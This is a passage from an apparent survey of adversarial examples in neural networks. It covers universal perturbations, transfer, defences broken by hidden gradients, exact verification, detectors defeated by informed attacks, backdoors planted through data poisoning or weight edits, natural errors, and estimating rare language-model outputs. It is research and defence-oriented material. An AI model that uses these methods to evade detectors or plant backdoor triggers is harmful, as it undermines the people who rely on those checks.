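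On CIFAR-10, images filtered through a robust network gave at least 79% of the original images' accuracy with every training method tested. For images filtered through an ordinary network, the figure fell as low as 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training, not "real" features.

The experiment's design may explain much of this difference. The images filtered through an ordinary network still mostly show the random starting image, which has nothing to do with the label. Training without labels favors representing that image over a faint pattern on top of it. The results do limit the sense in which such patterns are "useful", but a pattern can predict labels in new photographs even if it doesn't help reconstruct them.

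*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim to medical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) argues that the same features can mislead ordinary networks on unaltered test photographs. It identifies a set of photographs on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones. But any two networks that make different mistakes would yield such a set, so its existence alone does not show that these features are responsible.

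### One perturbation for thousands of images

If each adversarial example depended on a search fitted to one image, its perturbation should not work on other images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) searched for a single perturbation that would change the labels of most images. Their algorithm starts with no perturbation and goes through a set of images one by one. If the current perturbation does not change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest change that does, then shrinks the total if it exceeds the permitted size. It repeats this until the perturbation works on enough of the images.

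"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" used 10,000 ImageNet training images to compute one perturbation for each of six networks. Each perturbation changed pixel values by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. When added to 50,000 images that had not been used to compute it, the perturbation changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of them, depending on the network. These figures include images that the network had already misclassified. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, still changed the labels of more than 30% of new images.

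The algorithm searched only around the training images, so it cannot have fitted the perturbation to the 50,000 new ones. The perturbation it found did depend on the order in which it processed the training images. Five orders gave five perturbations that were almost at right angles to one another. Each network therefore has many universal perturbations, and a single run finds one of them.

The 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* takes such regularities as a sign that networks rely mainly on simple, brittle features of the data. But the learning procedure can have the same effect, as it does in the two-layer networks trained towards a large margin.

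### Why transfer is only partial

Universal perturbations also work on networks other than the one they were made for. The perturbation made for VGG-19 changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of labels on the other five networks. Across all pairs of different networks, the figure ranged from 39.2% to 74.0%. The algorithm had no access to the weights of the network being tested, so these errors cannot come from fitting the perturbation to that network.

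Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on the same kind of data are likely to learn the same fragile patterns, and a perturbation that reverses a pattern affects every network that uses it. To test this, they trained networks of five designs on the next-class images. The original network's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that learned more from these images. Nakkiran's examples fit the same trend, since they don't transfer to other networks and networks don't learn from them.

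Tramèr and colleagues measured how far apart the boundaries of different classifiers are. For two networks trained on MNIST, an attack had to move a digit an average distance of 1.64 to reach the first network's boundary. In the same direction, the second network's boundary was on average only 0.32 nearer or farther. An attack that moves the digit about a fifth farther than necessary will therefore often fool both. The boundaries of different kinds of classifier, such as a linear one and a deep network, were also usually closer to each other than to the digits. But the group also built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between linear and quadratic classifiers, although attacks could still fool them directly.

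In Nakkiran's test, about half of the standard adversarial examples failed to make a second network predict the target label, even though the two networks had the same design and training data. Some of these examples may exploit a quirk of the first network. Others may exploit a pattern that both networks learned, but fall just short of the second network's decision boundary or lead it to a different wrong label. The transfer rate alone does not show which of these happened.

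It also cannot separate the data from the learning procedure when the networks share both. Li and colleagues therefore kept the images the same and varied the training method. Adversarial examples transferred well between three network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. The size of the gap depended on the attack. Attacking the contrastive training objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but attacking a simplified version of that objective lowered it to 33.2%. So the fragile patterns may come from the images, but the training method affects which of them a network uses.

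### The attack selects the kind of error

Crawford and colleagues estimated how often a standard attack finds each kind of error. For every network they attacked, they trained four more from different random starting weights. They measured how much an adversarial perturbation changed the average output of those four, as a fraction of the usual difference between clean images of the two classes. When this fraction was close to zero, they called the adversarial example a bug. The table gives the share of successful CIFAR-10 attacks with a fraction below 0.10:

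| Limit on each value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Small attacks often exploit bugs, while larger ones almost always exploit patterns that the other networks share. The bug rates for the smallest perturbation limits may be too high, because a tiny perturbation could move the other networks' scores in the same direction without changing their confident outputs much.

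Another test avoids this problem and also supports the distinction. The group applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial images made with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Standard examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's method kept theirs 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them returned to the correct label.

Sharpness-aware training, in the table's last column, looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. It made bugs rarer but left the fragile patterns as fragile as before. The changes needed to manipulate them had an average Euclidean length of 0.38 with or without sharpness-aware training, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. This agrees with the claim by Engstrom and colleagues that repairing bugs is not enough.

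At a limit of 8/255, the standard attack finds almost no bugs (errors peculiar to one network), but Nakkiran's attack found one for 98.6% of its targets. Nearly every photograph therefore has both kinds of error within this limit, and the attacker's objective determines which kind the attack finds. Adversarial examples from one standard attack are a biased sample of the errors around a photograph, so finding few bugs among them is not evidence that the network has few.

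## What does the attacker contribute?

One reason to say that attackers create adversarial examples is that they influence which errors turn up. Another is that hardly any of these inputs would reach a network without an attacker. Cameras record a tiny fraction of the possible CIFAR-10 images, and adding random noise to a photograph usually doesn't produce an error. The attacker has to choose a photograph, a wrong label to aim for and a limit on the change, then run a search that uses the weights of a particular network. With different weights, the same search would return a different picture.

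The attacker chooses the picture, but the network's weights determine the label it gets. Let B be the set of all permitted versions of the chosen photograph, and let E be the error set, which contains every input the network mislabels. A successful attack finds a point in both B and E. The attacker decides what B is and how to search it, while E depends only on the weights and the right labels. If B and E don't overlap, every attack fails, however skilled the attacker. If attackers created the errors themselves, a skilled enough attacker could succeed with any photograph.

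### How each choice changes the result

How much an attacker must change an image depends heavily on the starting image. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, trained a 12-layer network to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10, then used several optimisation programs to look for the boundary point nearest to each picture. The nearest point they found was 0.178 away for one picture and 2.14 away for another. The network's input was 200 summary numbers for each picture instead of its pixels, so these distances are not comparable with those for other networks. An attacker with a limit of 0.5 could fool the network on the first picture but not on the second, if 2.14 really is the shortest distance. Gilmer and colleagues, who describe attacks as games with rules, distinguish attackers who must use a given image from attackers who can pick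 their own.

On the first picture, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also ran a standard attack, which raises the loss as far as it can within a distance of 0.5. It returned an image 0.494 away, almost three times as far as the boundary point, because its objective doesn't favor smaller changes. The directions to the two points were only 12.7° apart, and the straight line to the attack's image crossed the boundary well before reaching that image. The two searches may have stopped at different depths in the same region of errors.

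The target label can change the distance even more. For the panda photograph that Ford's group attacked, the nearest "miniature poodle" error they found was about eight times as far away as the nearest "indri". The permitted changes also vary, and Gilmer and colleagues' list ranges from changes that nobody could notice, through obvious ones that preserve the content, to any input at all. An attacker who may submit anything can choose any input that the network misclassifies, including the noise images that it classifies as horses.

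### What the attacker adds to the world

An attacker adds a file, a printed object or a sound that did not exist before. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a voice assistant that carries out a command hidden in a television advertisement. The assistant's weights already determine that it will unlock the door in response to this recording, but the door stays locked until someone makes the recording and broadcasts it. Sometimes the attacker has no original to alter, so the size of the perturbation matters little. For example, a person who wears a mask to pass as somebody else never shows the camera an undisguised face.

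Attackers also change how often errors occur, because a network's error rate in use depends on its inputs as well as its weights. A network that mislabels 5% of ordinary photographs may mislabel every picture that attackers supply.

Much of the attacker's power comes from acting after the defender. If attackers used a fixed method that ignored the network, the defender could collect the results and train a new network on them, as Gilmer and colleagues point out. But once training ends, the network's weights and errors no longer change, and an attacker who waits until then can tailor the search to those weights.

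### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack can fail because there is no error within the limit, or because the search missed one. Suppose that a classifier reads a single number x and computes the score

s(x) = 1 − 20 × ReLU(x − 0.55),

where the ReLU term is zero unless x is above 0.55. A positive score means label A, a negative score means label B, and the right label for every input is A. At x = 0.50 the ReLU term stays zero under small changes, so the gradient is zero. An attack that follows the gradient has no direction to take and does not move. Yet every input above 0.60 gets the wrong label, and an attacker with a limit of 0.12 could go as far as 0.62.

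Some defences have had the same effect on real networks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences without formal guarantees from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them hid the gradients. Some contained a step with no usable gradient, some made random choices on every run, and some put the image through such a long computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues worked around this by using a smooth approximation of the awkward step when computing gradients, or by averaging over the random choices. Six of the seven defences failed completely and the other failed partly. For four of the configurations they tested, the accuracies at a limit of about 8/255 were:

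| Defence | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding each pixel value as a row of zeros and ones (CIFAR-10) | 50% | 0% |
| The same encoding plus adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image with a generative model (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0% |

Each row compares two searches against the same defence, so the errors reflected in the last column already existed before the search found them. Adversarial training alone, one of the two defences that hid no errors, kept an accuracy of 47%. Adding the encoding lowered the accuracy because the network was then trained against a weaker attack.

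Training can also hide gradients by accident. Tramèr and colleagues found that the loss of some ImageNet networks trained against a one-step attack curved sharply near the images. That attack made one of these networks misclassify 26.6% of images, only slightly more than the 22.0% it got wrong without an attack. When they first moved each image a small random step, out of the sharply curved region, and then applied the one-step attack, the error rate rose to 64.8%, with the total change to each image kept within the same limit.

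Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of hidden gradients. For example, a single-step attack may work better than one with many steps, or an attack that can change the image without limit may succeed less than 100% of the time, even though it could replace the whole image. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that these signs do not cover every case, so a defence can pass the checklist while still hiding its gradients. Even many failed attacks cannot prove that a defence works, because a single later success would break it.

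### Proving that there is no error

Exact verification replaces the search with a proof. The one-number classifier has two cases to check. When x is at most 0.55, the ReLU is off and the score is 1, so there are no errors. Above 0.55, the ReLU is on and the score falls steadily as x rises. With a limit of 0.08, x can reach at most 0.58, where the score is still 0.4, so no permitted change causes an error. With a limit of 0.12, x can reach 0.62, where the score is −0.4, so an error exists. The gradient attack finds no error at either limit, so only the proof shows whether one exists.

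A larger ReLU network is also linear once we know which of its units are on, but n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, reduce this number by first proving that most units cannot switch within the permitted distance. In one MNIST network, only about 121 of the 4,804 units might switch around a typical digit. For each of the 10,000 test digits, their solver then either produced an error or proved that there was none. The table gives the number of digits with an error within the limit, for two networks of the same design that had each undergone robust training:

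| Limit on each value (scale 0 to 1) | Wrong with no change | Errors found by projected gradient descent | Errors found by exact verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 189 | 411 | 438 |
| 0.4 | 2,613 | 3,922 | 4,898 |

Excluding digits that the networks already got wrong, the attack missed 27 of 249 vulnerable digits at the smaller limit and 976 of 2,285 at the larger one. For the other 9,562 digits at the smaller limit, the proof shows that no attack, including any not yet invented, can create an adversarial example without changing the network or the rules.

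Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance to the nearest error to within 0.001. They repeatedly used a solver to check whether an error existed within a given distance, narrowing the range each time. They ran 90 searches on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units, using ten digits and nine wrong labels for each. In the 38 searches that finished, the nearest error was at an average distance of 0.038, measured by the largest change to any pixel, compared with 0.042 for the errors a strong attack had found. But in many cases the nearest error was 30% or 40% closer than the attack's, because the attack had first followed the gradient away from it.

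The same method shows that adversarial training can move errors instead of just hiding them. In the 35 searches that finished on both this network and an adversarially trained version, the average distance to the nearest error rose from 0.039 to 0.165, although in seven of them the error moved closer.

These proofs can take a lot of computation because the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports that an earlier exact method could take a few hours to check one input to a network with 300 hidden units. Tjeng and colleagues ran their solver on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, and it ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images, but this network misclassified 73% of unaltered test images. For networks that classify photographs accurately, researchers usually have to rely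 on attacks instead.

### Does optimisation leave a trace?

Even if attackers only select errors, there is reason to expect that the ones they select share a property that other errors lack. Photographs are mostly smooth, so they have more energy at low spatial frequencies than at high ones. *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) conjectures that perturbations follow a different pattern, because typical attacks have no term that controls the perturbation's frequencies. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, found that adversarial images put unusual weight on directions in which ordinary images vary little. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that, for the attacks it examined, a statistical test could distinguish a group of adversarial examples from training images when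 given 50 adversarial examples per class.

Detectors can also work on single images. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) used models like CLIP to measure how well each image matched a collection of general text descriptions. From the pattern of matches, their detector identified many adversarial images, including some from kinds of attack it had not been trained on.

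An attacker who knows about a detector can usually avoid leaving the trace it detects. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated all ten of the detectors they tested. One of them caught 98.5% of adversarial digits when the attack wasn't designed to evade it. When they attacked the network and this detector together, they succeeded every time, and the average Euclidean length of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. They conclude that people were wrong to think certain properties were intrinsic to adversarial examples. Changing an attack's settings can also defeat a detector, even when the attacker isn't trying to evade it. When Lu and colleagues trained their nearest-neighbour detectors on examples with a mixture of confidence levels, the detectors caught fewer than 45% of the examples from each attack the researchers tried.

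Training a detector against informed attackers helps only partly. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, added a second network that checks the first one's answers and rejects about 5% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, when attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, 57% of the adversarial examples that fooled the first network also got past the second. When the limit was instead a Euclidean distance of 3.0, 96% got past, so the second network rejected only 4% of them, no more than its rate for clean images. The type of limit may not be the only reason for the difference, because a Euclidean limit of 3.0 also lets attacks move farther from the original image than 8/255 per value does.

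Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a robust detector would give us a robust classifier for changes half as large, which suggests why reliable detection is so hard. Suppose a detector accepts a clean image, and every image it accepts within a distance ε of that one gets the right label. To classify an altered version within ε/2 of the clean image, we can look for any accepted image within ε/2 of the altered one and use its label. At least one exists, because the clean image itself qualifies. Any image we find this way is within ε of the clean one, so its label is right. The search could take impossibly long, but the classifier exists in principle. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the reported results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known, which makes those results hard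 to believe.

Most of these tests also compare attacked images with clean ones, but a trace of optimisation should distinguish attacked images from natural errors. *Facial Attributes* (2018) identifies unaltered photographs that a network misclassifies but would classify correctly after an imperceptible change, and these would make a suitable comparison group. If a detector also flagged them, it might be responding to how close an image is to the boundary, regardless of how the image was produced.

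An attacker who cannot see the weights may have to send the system many similar images and observe its answers. Those queries are evidence, outside the image, of how the attacker found an error. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that looks for such sequences of queries, but an attacker who has the weights does not need to send them.

### When the attacker does create the weakness

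Attackers can create errors if they can interfere with the network itself. In data poisoning, an attacker alters some of the training data. This can create a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the network give a chosen label whenever the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small mark. The network behaves normally on other inputs. An attacker with access to the weights can also plant a backdoor by changing them directly. If we train the same network without the interference and the trigger no longer works, the attacker caused those errors, even though they existed before anyone presented the trigger.

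However, a network can have a working backdoor trigger that nobody planted. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, used 20 types of planted backdoor as a guide to search 56 normally trained networks from the internet. They found 315 natural backdoors, and most of the planted types had a natural counterpart. Existing scanners for planted backdoors detected at most 65 of the 315. These natural triggers resemble universal perturbations, since the same change works on many images. The number of natural triggers must depend on how conspicuous a trigger is allowed to be, because pasting a large enough picture of a dog over a photograph would make almost any classifier label it "dog".

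Natural backdoors also make it harder to detect planted ones. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, warns that a clean network with such weaknesses may look to a scanner as if someone had tampered with it. It hypothesises that scanners raise more false alarms on networks with more natural weaknesses. Any trigger a scanner finds is a real weakness, but to tell whether an attacker planted it, investigators need evidence about how the network was trained.

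## Do such errors occur without an attacker?

In 2015, Goodfellow conceded that adversarial examples are "very unlikely to occur naturally". The same article describes them as synthetic, made by modifying real examples, and by that description none could ever occur naturally. The claim becomes testable if we define adversarial examples by location and ignore where they came from. Its truth then depends on which of these we count:

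- A natural error is any input from ordinary use that the network gets wrong, however far it lies from the inputs it gets right.
- A natural error with a correct neighbour lies close to another ordinary input that the network gets right. It is an adversarial example by location that nobody computed.
- A worst-case error is the input that a search finds among all the permitted changes to an image.

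### Photographs that fool networks

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 unaltered photographs that networks misclassify. Their collection, ImageNet-A, covers 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen so that any confusion between them would be a glaring mistake. They built it in four steps:

1. They downloaded photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, relying on the users' own tags for the labels.
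2. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ten crops of each photograph. They discarded the photograph if a network got any crop right or gave the right class more than 15% confidence.
3. They kept at most 15 photographs for each confusion, such as a Persian cat labelled "lynx".
4. They picked out by hand the clear pictures that showed only one class.

For dragonflies, these steps reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925, then to 1,452, and finally to 80, though the group could have picked hundreds more. The 8,925 are 11% of the total, but they still included wrongly tagged and poor images, so 11% is not the error rate for clear pictures.

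The background caused many of the mistakes. For example, networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. Their labels for a swimming alligator changed erratically from one frame to the next, and included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

Ordinary networks usually classify at least 90% of standard ImageNet photographs from these 200 classes correctly. The table compares several networks on ImageNet-A, including much larger recent ones from *Perception Encoder* (2025) and *DINOv3* (2025):

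| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 1.7% |
| ResNet-152, a deeper version | 6.1% |
| DeiT-base, an early vision transformer | 28.2% |
| DINOv3 | 86.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | 90.5% |
| Perception Encoder | 92.6% |

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate human accuracy at about 90%, so the best recent networks are now about as accurate as people on these photographs. This shows that the networks no longer share most of ResNet-50's failures, but it is weaker evidence about failures of their own. Perception Encoder still gets about 555 of the 7,500 wrong. The photographs also came from public websites, so some may have been in the newer networks' training data.

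### Is the filter an attacker?

Searching for photographs that a network gets wrong is an adversarial search, but one limited to existing photographs. It therefore proves that natural errors exist but doesn't measure how common they are. A network scores 0% on a test set made up only of its own mistakes, however rare those mistakes are among ordinary photographs.

The choice of photographs can greatly change a model's score. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) applied a different filter to ImageNet's own validation photographs, and the strongest model's accuracy was nearly 21 percentage points lower on the remaining photographs than on the full set.

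The filter does not so easily explain why other networks fail on the same photographs. DenseNet-121 was not used to choose them, yet its accuracy was also about 2%. If its mistakes were unrelated to ResNet-50's, it should have got about 90% right. The networks may fail on the same photographs partly because their designs and training data are similar. For language tasks, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that a filtered test can be especially hard for models built from the same pretrained model as the filter.

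ObjectNet avoids the problem because its makers did not choose photographs because a network had misclassified them. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), they crowdsourced photographs while controlling the backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. *DINOv3* reports 79.0% accuracy on ObjectNet, compared with 88.4% on ImageNet's validation photographs. So natural errors are common even in good recent networks, at least when objects appear from unusual angles.

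### One pen, a hundred frames

A misclassified photograph may not have a nearly identical one that the network classifies correctly. In *Really natural adversarial examples*, Pedraza, Deniz and Bueno (2021) looked for such pairs by recording about a hundred video frames of a motionless object with a fixed camera. The frames looked the same to a person and differed mainly in camera noise.

In frames taken through a microscope, their network mistook one kind of single-celled alga for another in 33 of 90 cases. (They give the rate as 63%, but 33 out of 90 is 37%.) When a webcam filmed a ballpoint pen, a standard ImageNet network labeled it "revolver" in 60% of frames and some kind of pen in most of the others. With a different webcam, the network mislabeled nearly half the frames.

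These are natural errors on images whose close neighbours the network classifies correctly, so what Goodfellow calls "very unlikely" does sometimes happen. But the rates apply only to the positions the group chose. In the webcam experiments, the group watched the network's output live and moved the object until the label began to flicker. No algorithm altered the pixels, but people had searched for a position where two labels nearly tied, so the experiments don't show how often a pen on a desk would be in such a position by chance.

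The distances support this reading. In one pen experiment, the misclassified frames averaged a Euclidean distance of 3.89 from the original, while the strongest attacks needed 0.69. If noise of length 3.89 were spread evenly over the network's 268,203 input values, it would typically move the image only about 0.0075 towards a flat boundary. A boundary at a distance of 0.69 would be about 90 standard deviations away, so no frame would cross it. But some frames were misclassified, so either the boundary was much closer than 0.69, or the camera's noise was concentrated in directions that affected the label.

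### Turning, shifting and unusual poses

Small camera movements change many pixels together, and random movements cause errors much more often than random noise does. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width and height. They compared one random movement per image, the worst of ten random movements, and the worst of a grid of 775:

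| Accuracy of an ordinary network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmoved image | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random movement | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of ten random movements | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst of 775 movements | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Random tries work here because a movement has only three numbers, an angle and two shifts. Ten random tries lowered accuracy more than a gradient attack, which left the CIFAR-10 network with 62.7% accuracy because it kept getting stuck at poor solutions. Losing the image's edges does not explain the errors. When the group added a black border so that nothing left the picture, the worst movement still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 6.6%.

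The table also suggests that some images are much more fragile than others. If every CIFAR-10 image had the same 39% chance of an error on each try, only 0.7% would be classified correctly on all ten tries, but 20.1% were. An average error rate can therefore hide images that a network repeatedly gets wrong in ordinary use. Adversarial training against small pixel changes did not help much, since a network trained that way classified only 58.3% of images correctly after one random movement.

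Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, studied a nearly invisible change, a shift of one pixel. They cut a slightly smaller picture out of a larger one and moved the cut by one pixel, as if the camera had turned very slightly. A random one-pixel shift changed the label that DINOv2, a predecessor of DINOv3, gave to 2.4% of ImageNet pictures, and the worst one-pixel shift changed the label for 6.6%. For OpenCLIP, another large network, the figures were 5.6% and 14.6%.

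Such a shift almost never changes what a picture shows, so when the label changes, at least one of the two labels must be wrong. Some pictures may have had a wrong label both before and after. The rest are natural errors with correct neighbours, and nobody had to search for the 2.4%. These neighbours are close in terms of camera movement, but a one-pixel shift can be a large perturbation by the usual norms because it moves every sharp edge in the picture.

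Larger changes of pose produce far more errors. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rendered 3D models of 30 objects, such as fire engines and school buses, against a plain background. Inception-v3 recognised 83.2% of the renders from common viewpoints. When the group chose the rotation and position at random, the network recognised only 3.09% of the renders of the median object. Turning a correctly classified object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees could cause an error. Nearly all the poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled two other ImageNet networks.

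The 3.09% does not estimate accuracy on the road, because buses there are rarely upside down. Many of the random poses also made the object look very small. But Alcorn and colleagues found real photographs of objects in misclassified poses, such as overturned vehicles, and reproduced the errors with their models. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places this study on the boundary between adversarial robustness and generalisation to new kinds of data, because the change in pose can be large.

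Networks also differ in which natural errors they make. *RobustART* (2021) describes ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and simulated weather, to validation photographs, with each kind at five strengths. DINOv3 has a lower error score on ImageNet-C than Perception Encoder (19.6 against 22.7), but Perception Encoder does better on ImageNet-A in the same comparison.

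### One in a million, a billion times

How often a natural error matters depends on how often people use the system. If each use has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, a billion uses will produce

1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000 failures on average.

If the uses are independent, the total will almost always fall between 900 and 1,100. Yet a test on 10,000 random inputs has only a 1% chance of revealing even one failure:

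| Chance of failure per use | Average failures in a billion uses | Chance that 10,000 random tests reveal one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10²⁸ | 1 in 10¹⁹ | 1 in 10²⁴ |

Real uses of a network are often not independent. If a network misreads one particular road sign in the evening light, every car that uses the network may misread it every evening. The average error rate over all roads could still be one in a million, but the thousand failures would all happen at that sign.

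The last row gives the chance that random noise five times as long as the distance to the boundary moves a CIFAR-10 image across a flat boundary. Even if the classifier had been used a billion times a second since the Big Bang, or about 4 × 10²⁶ times in total, this failure would probably never have happened. A gradient attack on the same boundary reaches the error in a single step.

The frequency of errors under random draws is therefore a poor measure of the danger from someone who searches for them. Even without gradients, a person who can run a million random tries has a 63% chance of finding a one-in-a-million failure, and can then reuse that input. Attackers cause practically all errors that need a precise combination of thousands of pixel changes, so Goodfellow's statement is right about those errors, but it is wrong about errors caused by a small turn of the camera.

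### Rare outputs of language models

Language models answer so many requests that even very rare outputs can occur. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, and later Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried to estimate how often a model produces a particular output when that is too rare to observe by ordinary sampling. The quantity is

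q = the probability that M(x) = t, for a text x drawn from a distribution D.

Here M(x) is the token (a word or piece of a word) that the model scores highest after reading x, and t is a chosen target token. The model always outputs its highest-scoring token, so each text has one fixed output, as each image does in a classifier. The target stands in for a harmful output and need not be an error. These experiments concern how often an output occurs and do not test whether a similar text gives a different one.

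The later study considers values of q between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To estimate a one-in-a-billion probability to within about 10% by plain sampling, one would need roughly 100 occurrences, and so 100 billion texts. The studies compare several cheaper methods:

- Importance sampling deliberately draws more of the texts that are likely to produce the target, then gives each a lower weight to correct for this. It can be right on average, but if it finds no text that works, its estimate is zero.
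- Quadratic logit decomposition extrapolates from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. It splits each text's activations into two parts, one of which points towards the target, and combines every first part with every second part. From 10,000 texts it gets 100 million combinations.
- Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into steps. If a tenth of cases pass each of nine successive thresholds, the probability of passing them all is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion, and each tenth is easy to measure.

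The extrapolation assumes that the two parts are independent. Suppose the target requires both to be unusually large, and each is large for one text in 1,000. Recombining them gives an estimate of one in a million, but the true probability could be anywhere from zero, if the two are never large in the same text, to one in 1,000, if they always are. In the experiments, the method mostly overestimated the probability of rare events. Parulekar and Liu's version of splitting avoids this assumption, but it draws activations from a fitted distribution instead of from real texts, so its accuracy depends on how good the fit is.

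The best method depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Both studies use a loss that, for a true probability q and an estimate p, equals

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton dealt with the zeros by adjusting each method's estimates using known true probabilities. After this adjustment, the best importance-sampling method had average losses of 2.2 and 3.2 in two of their comparisons, against 3.8 and 4.9 for the extrapolation. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would know the true probabilities in real use, and propose a loss that stays finite at zero. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat the extrapolation on one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. When they penalised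 underestimates heavily, the extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate.

These models are tiny by current standards, and no one has yet shown that the methods work on large ones. Even a perfect estimate would hold only for the distribution D. An output with a probability of one in a billion on ordinary English text might be common on computer code, and someone who has found a text that produces it can submit that text every time.

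## What follows for making networks robust?

Blocking one attack does not remove a fixed network's errors, and a different search may still find them. Removing them requires changing the function the network computes, by retraining or redesigning the network. The alternative is to protect the network so that fewer people can exploit its errors, but this does not prevent the errors that a small turn of the camera can cause without any attacker.

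Ordinary training rewards correct labels regardless of how close the boundary is in input space, so a defence should change what training rewards. Some fragile patterns predict the right label, so a network that stops using them may lose accuracy. The theorems on inevitability are no reason to stop looking for robust classifiers, because photographs occupy far too little of image space for the theorems to rule them out.

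### Testing for the worst case

Because random noise misses most nearby errors, testers have to search for them deliberately or prove that none exist. The usual search is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses to rank networks. A network that passes under one norm, or measure of a change's size, may still fail under another. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, attacks ten networks from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard under three norms: the largest change to any value, the Euclidean length of the change, and the sum of all the changes. It reports worst-case failures that tests under a single norm miss.

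Noise is still useful as a quick check on a defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had seemed to work only because they hid the gradients, and none of them made the network more accurate in Gaussian noise. A defence that moves the boundary away from the inputs usually does, so high robust accuracy with no improvement in noise is suspicious. The adversarially trained MNIST network is an exception, because it became less accurate in noise.

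### What adversarial training changes

For a linear score, we can calculate the exact effect of adversarial training, which trains against the worst permitted change. The earlier score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and the score 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 both equal 5 at the point (2, 1). An attacker who may change each value by ε can lower either score by ε times the sum of its coefficients, so the first can fall to 5 − 7ε but the second only to 5 − 4ε. Based on this point alone, ordinary training would not favour either score, but adversarial training would favour the second because its coefficients have a smaller sum.

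Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a similar result for two-layer ReLU networks. For one simple loss, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty on how much the output can change within the permitted distance. They show that as the amount of data and the width of the network grow and the permitted distance shrinks to zero, training selects from the most accurate classifiers one that keeps a combination of the function's complexity and the average size of its gradient small. If the attacker's limit applies to each value separately, the size of the gradient is the sum of its absolute values, which is the 7 or the 4 in the example.

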